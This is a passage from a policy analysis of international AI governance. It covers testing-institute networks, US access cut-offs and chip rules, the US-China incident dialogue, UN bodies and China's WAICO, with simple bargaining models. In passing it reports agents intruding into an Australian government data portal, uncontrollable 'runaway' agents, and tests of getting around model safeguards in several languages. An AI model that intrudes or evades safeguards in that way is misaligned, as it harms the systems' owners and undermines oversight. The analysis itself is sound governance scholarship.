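The new terms did bring in the other industrial countries, though. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 110-9* notes that most NATO members joined only after the 1994 agreement, and that by October 2007 only Turkey and the United States had not. Without the new terms, the others might well have mined under a separate arrangement. In 1984 eight industrial countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan, had already agreed to avoid overlapping claims. The Convention now has 172 parties, and no country except the United States is known to accept applications to mine international waters on its own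 authority.

That isolation could be expensive for American licensees. Suppose a mine costs 80 units to build and run, and its metals would sell for 100. If there is a 25% chance that buyers refuse the metals because of the legal dispute, expected sales fall to 75 and the mine isn't worth building. Carvalho has warned of this kind of problem, according to The Maritime Executive's *ISA chief warns that unlicensed deep sea mining ores will be hard to sell*. Some speakers at a NOAA hearing doubted that the United States could process the nodules itself, according to JD Supra's *NOAA Hearing Provides First Look at Public Sentiment on Deep-Sea Mining Applications*. If they are right, the company may need a smelter in a country that belongs to the Authority. The US government could remove much of the risk by promising to buy the metals, but taxpayers would then bear it.

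Companies also appear to have valued the Authority's approval. The Metals Company's subsidiaries obtained contracts from it in 2011 and 2012, long before the parent company turned to Washington. Lockheed Martin already had American licences but also acquired contracts from the Authority through a British subsidiary, which it sold in 2023.

But these companies gave up very little by obeying the rules, because nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially and no company has applied to the Authority for permission. In the joining model, the prize was close to zero for most of this period, so the United States had little reason either to join the Authority or to defy it. The lack of violations before 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the Authority can restrain a leading state.

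The concessions were probably still worth making, because they brought in the countries whose refusal to buy or process the metals could now hurt American licensees. An AI safety institution without the United States would have less time to build that kind of membership. The Authority had three decades before anyone was ready to mine, whereas American companies already sell frontier models worldwide.

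## AI arrangements shaped by the United States

The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, but it has taken part in some international work on AI safety. In 2024 it helped found a network of government institutes that test AI models, and in 2026 it agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. That year it also put new limits on which foreigners could use American models and chips.

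### A network of testing institutes

In November 2024 the US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. China and India were absent, and Kenya was the only African member. The members agreed to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, but they signed no treaty, and none had to admit another member's testers or act on a test result.

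Their joint exercises were meant to find out whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results when testing the same model. American, British and Singaporean testers led the first one, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a text they supplied. They found that small differences in how an institute ran a test could change the result.

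Conflicting scores from two institutes would be a serious problem for mutual recognition of test results. Suppose a model has to answer 80% of questions correctly to pass, and each institute draws its own 500 questions. If one records 82% and the other 79%, the model passes in one country and fails in the other. With samples of that size, institutes using identical methods would differ by three points or more about a quarter of the time by chance. Differences in method would add further variation.

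Singapore led a second exercise in 2025. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some prompts were requests for help with crimes, and others were attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The AI systems used to mark the answers also varied in reliability. A Kenyan regulator would therefore learn little about how a model behaves in Kiswahili from a certificate based only on English tests.

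The third exercise, also in 2025, covered agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on hacking. The testers used open and closed models and concentrated on how to run such tests, since methods for testing agents were still new. The published accounts of the second and third exercises list nine participating members, not including the United States.

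In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. But the department also told it to look for security flaws and foreign influence in other countries' AI systems, and to protect American companies from foreign rules that the government considers burdensome. That last duty makes the center unlikely to support an international standard that American developers dislike, even if its own scientists approve of it.

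The network also changed its name, so neither name now contains the word "safety". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

The network does well on several of the six tests of control in the opening section, largely because it has so little power. No member can force through or block a binding decision, since the network doesn't make any. Each government pays for its own institute and chooses its own staff. The network also survived when the United States became less involved, so being able to leave gave the United States less control than it might have seemed to in 2024.

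It gives members little access they would not otherwise have. The first two exercises used open-weight models, which anyone can test. To examine an unreleased American model, a member needs the developer's consent, which the US government could probably block.

### Access that Washington can withdraw

Foreigners can lose access even to models already on sale. According to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, which cut off every foreign user. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* describes the demand as pressure to disable the models worldwide in response to a hacking incident linked to China. Foreign users later regained access.

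The security reason for shutting off every user is that it is the quickest way to stop hackers from using a model when the government can't tell which accounts are theirs. But it is a very blunt response, because a Canadian hospital loses access along with a Chinese intelligence service.

European governments had feared a shutdown of GPS, which Lewis thought would never happen. With AI, a shutdown did happen. A government that relies on an American model now has a good reason to keep a backup, which costs much less than a set of satellites. The government can download a Chinese open-weight model, and nobody can later withdraw that copy.

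Suppose an American model is worth 10 units a year to a ministry and the Chinese model would be worth 8. If Washington cuts off access for a year, the ministry loses 10 units if it has no backup, but only 2 if it can switch to the Chinese model. With that backup, threatening a cut-off gives Washington only a fifth as much leverage, even if the ministry still uses the American model in normal times.

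At its summit in France that June, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. This resembles the case in the backbone model where a large network cuts off one rival but stays connected to most others. The Next Web points out that nobody consulted the poorer countries outside the group. Zhao Haibing, vice chair of China's main economic planning agency, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to developing technology.

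For the allies, being a trusted partner would be better than being cut off without warning, but Washington would still decide who counts as trusted, which models they can use and for how long. A partner most needs to know what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. To find out, it may need to test the model months before customers get it, with some safeguards switched off. Permission to use the finished product, with its safeguards on, does not by itself include that access.

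The United States also tightened its control over chips. Export rules had restricted which chips a Chinese company could buy, but it could still rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. By Belfield's figures in the section on nuclear energy, a company renting 100,000 advanced chips could reach his threshold for a frontier model in about 29 days without importing any. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

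AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the restrictions extend to overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a licence, though Bessent said it had ordered few.

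These rules also affect the countries that host the data centres. A government that offered land and electricity to attract one may find that Washington decides which customers the centre can serve. Trump has since gone further, saying at a press conference on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

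If he follows through, middle powers will lose one of their few sources of leverage. Forethought's plan for a shared AGI project puts half of the computing power outside the United States so that other members could switch it off. Bostrom similarly suggests spreading data centres across countries to make it harder for one government to seize a company. Neither safeguard works if all the data centres are in the United States.

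China also has some leverage. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later in November. Trump conceded that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to sell it any. The restrictions may therefore lengthen the American lead for a few years, then reduce American leverage as China makes more of its own chips.

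The United States decides who gets access to the technology. No shared body exists in which foreign governments could vote on or veto its decisions, so they can only accept its terms, bargain with it, or look for another supplier.

### American leadership with or without China

Some of the companies affected have asked for a more organised arrangement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind called at the G7 summit for a US-led coalition to set international rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, according to The Next Web. The hosts had not invited China to the summit. In 2026, OpenAI proposed a US-led international agency that would include China.

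Developers have a commercial reason to want such a body. A company that faces restrictions at home would like its foreign competitors to face them too, as DuPont did with CFCs. A coalition of allies would leave out the Chinese companies that are closest behind, so OpenAI's version would spread the restrictions more evenly. It would also do more for safety if it worked, because a warning system or a testing standard is much less useful without China, the second most advanced AI state.

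Whether China accepted American leadership would depend on what it meant in practice. In Intelsat, the United States held 61% of the votes and an American company served as manager. The 1994 terms for the seabed authority offered the United States a guaranteed seat and some power to block decisions. China could accept this much weaker form of leadership more easily, since it might receive the same rights.

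If the United States instead had 52% of the votes, as in Forethought's plan, and a simple majority decided which models to test, the agency could order an inspection of every Chinese model and no American ones. China could only refuse or leave. Its departure would badly damage the agency, which would give China some bargaining power, but China would have to threaten to leave each time it wanted to use that power.

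A rule that required separate American and Chinese majorities, as the Montreal Protocol's fund requires of its two groups, would remove that danger. But it would also let either government block an inspection of its own companies, so the agency would fail the test on vetoes even though it passed the one on votes.

The American president may not want to lead such an agency. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A company can propose that its government lead an agency, but it can't make the government agree. It could still offer outside testers access to its own models without waiting for a treaty, unless Washington stopped it.

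### What the two governments agreed in September

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. In May 2026 the two governments said they would work together on AI guardrails but gave few details. Before the talks in September, Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected the two sides to try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

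A White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported both but called the technology artificial intelligence.

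"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use it. Chinese official texts kept using "AI", so either the leaders understood the agreement differently or Beijing decided not to apply it. The difference in wording would matter more if the two governments wrote binding rules, because many people use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than humans. A rule for "SI incidents" might seem to exclude the ordinary agents that caused trouble in 2026.

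The dialogue is also unusual in being tied to trade talks. China's commerce ministry says it is part of the US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and they held the dialogue's first session between 20 and 23 September. The White House, however, listed the dialogue with security matters, separately from trade.

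This arrangement probably helped the two sides agree quickly, since the same officials were already meeting. But it could tie AI safety to disputes over tariffs and chips. The current trade truce has a deadline of 10 January 2027. If the trade talks broke down, either government might suspend the AI dialogue as well, just when both would most need a way to prevent misunderstandings.

### Who would call, and why anyone would believe them

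In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. It was also unclear who would answer. Bessent and He are economic officials, but if an AI agent broke into a power grid, the people who understood what had happened would more likely be at a cybersecurity agency or the company that had lost control of the agent.

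The two governments agreed at the same time to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An intrusion into a military network might fall under either channel. Unless someone decides beforehand which to use, officials could lose time choosing during the crisis.

Even with a clear definition and a prompt answer, each government would still have to decide whether to trust the other. Suppose that in a year one government traces 100 serious intrusions to the other country. Ten are accidents involving runaway agents, and 90 are deliberate. The other government truthfully reports all ten accidents but also claims that 30 of the deliberate attacks were accidents. Only 10 of its 40 claims of an accident are then true, so the first government would be unwise to relax.

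Suppose instead that the sender also had to hand over the agent's logs, which record its instructions and what it did. If the sender could convincingly fake only two sets of logs, the message would be true 10 times in 12, or 83%, which would make the channel worth having. But logs can also reveal how a company builds and instructs its agents, so, as with inspections, the sender has to weigh the benefit of being believed against the harm of exposing secrets.

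The United States and China have less reason to deceive each other about some dangers. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said future talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Neither government gains if a terrorist group learns to make a pathogen. The channel could be useful on these subjects even with little verification, because a warning would usually benefit both the sender and the receiver.

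The channel includes only the United States and China. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal, but under the September agreement the United States would have no duty to tell Australia about a similar incident. It would have to tell China only if the United States and China had agreed that the incident qualified.

### What Shenzhen added

On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare testing methods.

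Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi also called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and the Chinese account includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The US government had not published its own account by the next day.

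The most specific news came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | "Super intelligence", by agreement between the leaders | "Artificial intelligence" |
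| **Next exchange after September** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Place of the dialogue** | Listed with security matters | Part of the trade consultations |
| **Human control, after Shenzhen** | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, according to Xi |

If Bessent described it correctly, the understanding goes beyond the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But he first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The difference matters for a ship's defences, which may have to shoot down an incoming missile within seconds. That would be a military decision but perhaps not a major action, so the second version might allow the machine to fire without the human involvement that the first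 requires.

Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. An officer who has three seconds to approve a recommendation has hardly any time to disagree with it, even though a human is technically involved.

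Trump said it was positive to have safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", but when a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). The meeting itself therefore had not settled what counts as an incident, although officials may have been working on definitions, since presidents often leave these to them.

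Trump and Xi also differ on how much they want to control AI. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi talked about managing AI and keeping it under human control. His foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, which the Trump administration opposes. China therefore presents the bilateral dialogue as a route to wider rules, while Trump appears to value the dialogue partly because it requires no rules.

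On the six tests, no single state controls the dialogue. It has no votes, shared budget or headquarters. Each government chooses its own officials and decides which incidents to reveal, and neither has a right to examine the other's models. Either government could end the dialogue by refusing to take part, while other states have no say in it.

Any further agreement may have to wait for the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump will host near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), a Romanian report, lists the summit's main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The two leaders also have to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce there, so AI may get little of their time.

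### Whether a lead makes talking easier

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve these talks. A president who thinks his country is winning can talk to its rival without looking weak or fearing that he will give away too much. By contrast, most of the arguments in the section on why leaders hold back suggest that a state far ahead should be reluctant to cooperate.

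Chan's view is compatible with the joining model, in which the leader refuses because joining means giving up part of the prize. A hotline doesn't require that. If the leader's chance of winning, *q*, is the same with or without the hotline, the hotline is worth (*r_a* − *r_i*)(*L* + *qB*) to it. This value rises with *q* because a leader that expects to win has more to lose if a disaster destroys the prize.

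Suppose the hotline cuts the risk of disaster from 10% to 9%, a disaster costs the leader 200 units, and the prize is worth 100. The hotline is then worth 2.8 units to a leader with an 80% chance of winning and 2.5 units to one with a 50% chance. The difference is small, so the political reason Chan gives probably matters more. A leader would also refuse the talks if it thought they would help its rival catch up even slightly, for example by reducing the leader's chance of winning from 80% to below about 77%. Exchanging testing methods might help the rival that much, though exchanging phone numbers is unlikely to.

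According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators instead said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. That motive is also plausible, since a leading state that expects to lose its lead may want rules in place while it can still influence them. We would expect talks under either explanation, so the fact that they took place doesn't show which is right.

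The US government's other actions support Chan's explanation a little more. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that the United States was leading, China was second and "Whoever wins SI wins". Someone who believed the lead was already slipping away might have sought limits on how powerful models can become, but Trump did not want them. The new chip rules fit either explanation, since a government might restrict chips to protect a comfortable lead or to save a shrinking one.

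Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. What Washington has agreed to so far is consistent with this. Chan thinks "a grand bargain, or some kind of arms control treaty for AI" is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A confident leading state may be willing to talk, and even to exchange warnings, but still refuse to let others inspect its models.

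## AI bodies formed without United States leadership

Most governments have no part in the arrangements described so far. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 took part in none of seven major AI initiatives, according to *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), the final report of the Secretary-General's expert advisory group. Three later efforts went ahead without American leadership: two UN bodies, an organisation that China founded in Shanghai, and a joint appeal by 22 political leaders.

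### A panel and a Dialogue at the United Nations

The same expert group recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss AI policy. The General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025, after months of talks led by Spain and Costa Rica.

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many Western states wanted independent experts picked on merit, while many developing countries wanted governments to have a say in choosing the members. In February 2026 the Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve the 40 members over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

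Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, chair the panel, which has a three-year mandate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report. According to the report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The panel also warns that it may be too late to act once the evidence of a danger is clear.

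The two chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the findings easier for rival governments to accept, but somebody else has to turn them into rules. The panel's job is to assess existing research, so it can't require a company to let it test a model.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN member states, as well as companies and researchers. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months beforehand. Governments were the only group to put "capacity-building" (getting the skills, computing power and institutions to use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. A leading state that offers training and cheap access may therefore win more support from governments than one that offers inspections.

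The Dialogue can't bind anyone. Its main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, concedes that this cannot constrain the United States or China, but argues that it could help other countries make their rules work together. Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Countries could do this without the leading states' permission, just as an adapter in Katz and Shapiro's theory needs none from the owner of the larger network.

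Funding is less certain. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing, and an earlier UN report considered voluntary ways to finance such work. With voluntary funding, no single state can stop the work by refusing a compulsory payment, but a few rich donors could still leave it underfunded. The Dialogue is also authorized to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

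### What Washington objected to

On 24 September 2025, the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue, the Security Council debated AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". CSIS reports that the United States was the only country to push back.

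The administration had given some of its reasons that July in its AI Action Plan, which said that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that China had growing influence over them. At the Security Council, Kratsios proposed instead that American AI become the world's benchmark and that partners build their own systems on secure American infrastructure. A government that expects its companies' products to become the standard has little reason to negotiate one in a body where it has one of 193 votes.

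The United States was also ahead in AI when it took a different position, so its lead doesn't fully explain this one. In 2019 it endorsed AI principles at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. Some of the difference comes from who was president. But most of those earlier steps created no duties, and the United States had led or shaped several of them, so they don't show that an earlier administration would have accepted a UN body with real powers.

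The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The absence of more senior Americans gave others more opportunity to exert influence. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a large Chinese delegation promoting free Chinese models to ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia at an AI summit that overlapped with the Dialogue.

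### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the agreement creates an independent organisation of governments, based in Shanghai, which will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and work to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, also lists wider access to AI technology as an aim.

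Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists ten African states in WAICO, including Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. The others are 12 Asian countries, four from Latin America, and three from Europe (Belarus, Russia and Serbia). At a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some speakers described WAICO as an exercise in optics. They said correctly that it had no Western participants, but they also said it had few African ones, which appears to be wrong.

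More countries joined within weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify. The organisation was still preparing to start work.

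The charge that WAICO is about optics has more support when it comes to China's commitments. In July, President Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. If all of these went to WAICO's 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. He also promised cooperation centres with South-East Asian countries and the African Union, and an AI system for weather warnings. Veronika Blablová, one of the researchers in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly puts a formal label on what China was already doing with individual countries.

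Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, writing in the same collection, takes it more seriously. He argues that an organisation can change what governments consider normal by training officials and setting technical standards, even if it never replaces anything. He thinks China wants to make state control over information the norm.

WAICO might also compete with the UN, although Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of earlier Chinese proposals, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report that the Chinese-run World Internet Conference organised a few months after Li's speech, treats WAICO as one contribution to a system centred on the UN.

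*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, gives two readings of WAICO. In the first, it is a rival meant to set standards before the UN can agree on any. In the second, it does the same work as the proposed Global Fund and could merge with it. Alvin Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference, thinks the first describes China's intentions and the second describes what WAICO does. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status, which would require little of them and would at least let them see the rules.

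### Could China control it?

The six tests from the opening section apply to China as they did to the United States. The table compares WAICO with the UN bodies.

| Test | UN panel and Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes** | One per state in the Assembly, which can't bind members on AI | Unclear |
| **Vetoes** | None in the Assembly | Unclear |
| **Money** | Voluntary, for the proposed fund | Unclear, but China has promised the first programmes |
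| **Staff and location** | The Assembly approves the panel; the next Dialogue is in New York | Headquarters in Shanghai |
| **Access to the technology** | No right to examine models | No such right announced |
| **Power to walk out** | The UN bodies continued despite American opposition | China's exit would remove the host and the most advanced member |

Xinhua's account of the WAICO agreement includes neither a voting rule nor a scale of contributions, and both are serious omissions. Blablová wrote in August that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would function. A government can't tell from WAICO's aims alone which decisions it could block. The Europeans who joined Intelsat in 1964 could work this out because they knew that the United States would have 61% of the votes.

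If each member had one vote, China would have 1 of 38, or 2.6%, but it might still have more influence than that. If it also paid 80% of the budget, the other 37 could vote for a programme that China disliked and then lack the money to run it. China could also delay visas for staff or visitors it didn't want in Shanghai. The United States has a similar power over visitors to New York, though its 1947 agreement with the UN obliges it to admit delegates.

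China has so far offered better access to the technology than the United States, because many of its leading models are open-weight. But the companies choose to release the weights, and Beijing may restrict this. Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including some not yet released.

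Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to stop publishing weights. He suggests that the heads may not have heard about the plan, that officials may disagree about it, or that it may be narrower than the reports implied. If the controls took effect, members would keep the copies they had already downloaded, but those would fall behind newer models. A ministry whose Chinese backup was worth 8 units this year might find it worth only 4 in two years, and Beijing would then have the same kind of leverage that Washington has now.

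A US State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese offers begin as partnership and end in dependency. Some of the countries involved seem aware of that danger. Cameroon, one of the first signatories, is testing a small model for its civil servants on a mainframe from the American company IBM. Chinese firms built Tanzania's fibre network with Chinese loans, but the country is developing a model that local companies can build on with either Chinese or American AI. Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement three days after Capelouto's article appeared.

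### Twenty-two leaders and a call for control

In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, sets out the call's demands. Companies should publish safety protocols, backed by mandatory testing and outside review. Governments should agree on common standards and tell each other about serious incidents. The UN should consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance, and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The column compares this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

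The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and Kazakhstan. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign. The signatories asked the UN only to consider creating a body that would need a budget and a voting rule, so the call itself has neither.

Some of what it asks for could start at once, because the signatories don't need American or Chinese consent to tell each other about incidents. Australia, for example, could describe what happened when OpenAI's agents got into its government data portal, but it could not supply the agents' logs, which belong to an American company. International testing of unreleased models would face the same access problem.

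Days after the launch, Trump and Xi agreed to set up their own channel for incidents, which other states have no right to use. The Tribune's column warns that the two governments could go on to set rules for everyone else. It suggests that countries such as India could resist this by helping to define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the definitions. Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, so there may still be time to do this.

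### Why followers break ranks

Even if most countries want more say over frontier AI, they may not join in pressing the leading states for it. Each may do better from a private deal, even when joint pressure would be best for the group.

Suppose ten middle powers want the right to test American models before release. Washington offers each a private deal worth 5 units, such as reliable access to finished models, to drop the demand. If all ten refuse, Washington concedes and each gets something worth 8. If any accepts, the campaign fails and those that refused get 1. A government should refuse only if it thinks the chance that the other nine will refuse is above about 57%, because 8 × 0.57 + 1 × 0.43 is about 5. To reach that threshold, it would have to be about 94% sure of each of them, because 0.94⁹ is about 0.57.

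This is an assurance game like the one in the opening section, and cooperation is easier if the group can still succeed after losing members. If eight of the ten were enough, a government would need to be only about 74% sure of each partner. Washington would then have to win over three states to break the group. It might well succeed, because a state would prefer a private deal worth 9 even to certain success with the group, and giving three states 9 units each takes far less than giving ten states 8 each.

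In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models, which gave affected countries a strong reason to demand joint guarantees. Later that month, ten new partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

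Costa Rica, which had helped lead the talks that created the UN Dialogue, joined too. So did El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue's first session two weeks later. Kazakhstan went furthest. It joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, then signed the call for control in September.

These countries haven't necessarily betrayed anyone. Signing a statement requires very little of them, and a weak state has good reason to stay on friendly terms with two powers when either might cut it off. Belonging to several groups may even get it a better offer from each. But its partners would need to know whether it would turn down a private deal when it had to choose, and none of these memberships shows that.

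### What followers could withhold

The follower states' strongest leverage comes from chipmaking equipment, especially ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Unlike a UN resolution, withholding these machines could slow the leader down.

An embargo would take effect slowly, though, because existing machines would keep running. If today's factories make 100 units of advanced chips a year and new machines would have raised that to 130, an embargo would cut next year's supply by 23%. Much of the damage would also fall first on Taiwan, where the most advanced factories are. ASML's machines contain important American parts, so Washington could retaliate against the company directly. The Netherlands has also just joined the American supply-chain group, so an embargo on the United States looks very unlikely.

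Threatening to sell the machines to China instead would alarm Washington more. Chinese contacts told Graylin that their country was roughly five years from a usable machine of its own, so the threat would remain useful for some time. But carrying it out would help the country in second place race faster, which conflicts with the coalition's aim of more caution.

Data centres give other countries less leverage over the United States. According to the UN panel, countries other than the United States and China together have about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If they switched off every machine, American companies would still have their 75%. These countries would have even less leverage if Trump kept his promise to stop American companies building data centres abroad.

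Countries that host advanced American chips may have had more power over China. Graylin reports that Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on such chips, which they reach through partners abroad. A host country could have asked for test results in return for access. The American rules of November 2026 on remote access to chips now give Washington much of the control over that access.

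### Pooled money and shared markets

Followers could also build something of their own. This would require no concession from a leader and would give them a better alternative to a deal with one. Chatham House recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries share computing power and expertise. It points to the EU's plans and to a Brazilian programme that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners.

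A coalition without the United States can't catch up with it by pooling existing computing power. If the coalition has ten per cent of the world's largest AI supercomputers, that is less than a seventh of the American share. But testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a joint testing centre is much more realistic. Suppose a centre costs 12 units a year and is worth 2 units a year to each of ten members. None would build it alone, but if they split the cost equally, each pays 1.2 for a net gain of 0.8. Members can discourage free riding by sharing detailed results only with those that pay.

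Countries that pooled their money would still have to agree on what to buy. Since governments at the UN put capacity-building ahead of safety, a pooled fund might well pay for training and computing power. That could help poor countries a great deal without improving anyone's understanding of the dangers of frontier models. A testing centre could test only models already released, unless its members had a way to make developers cooperate.

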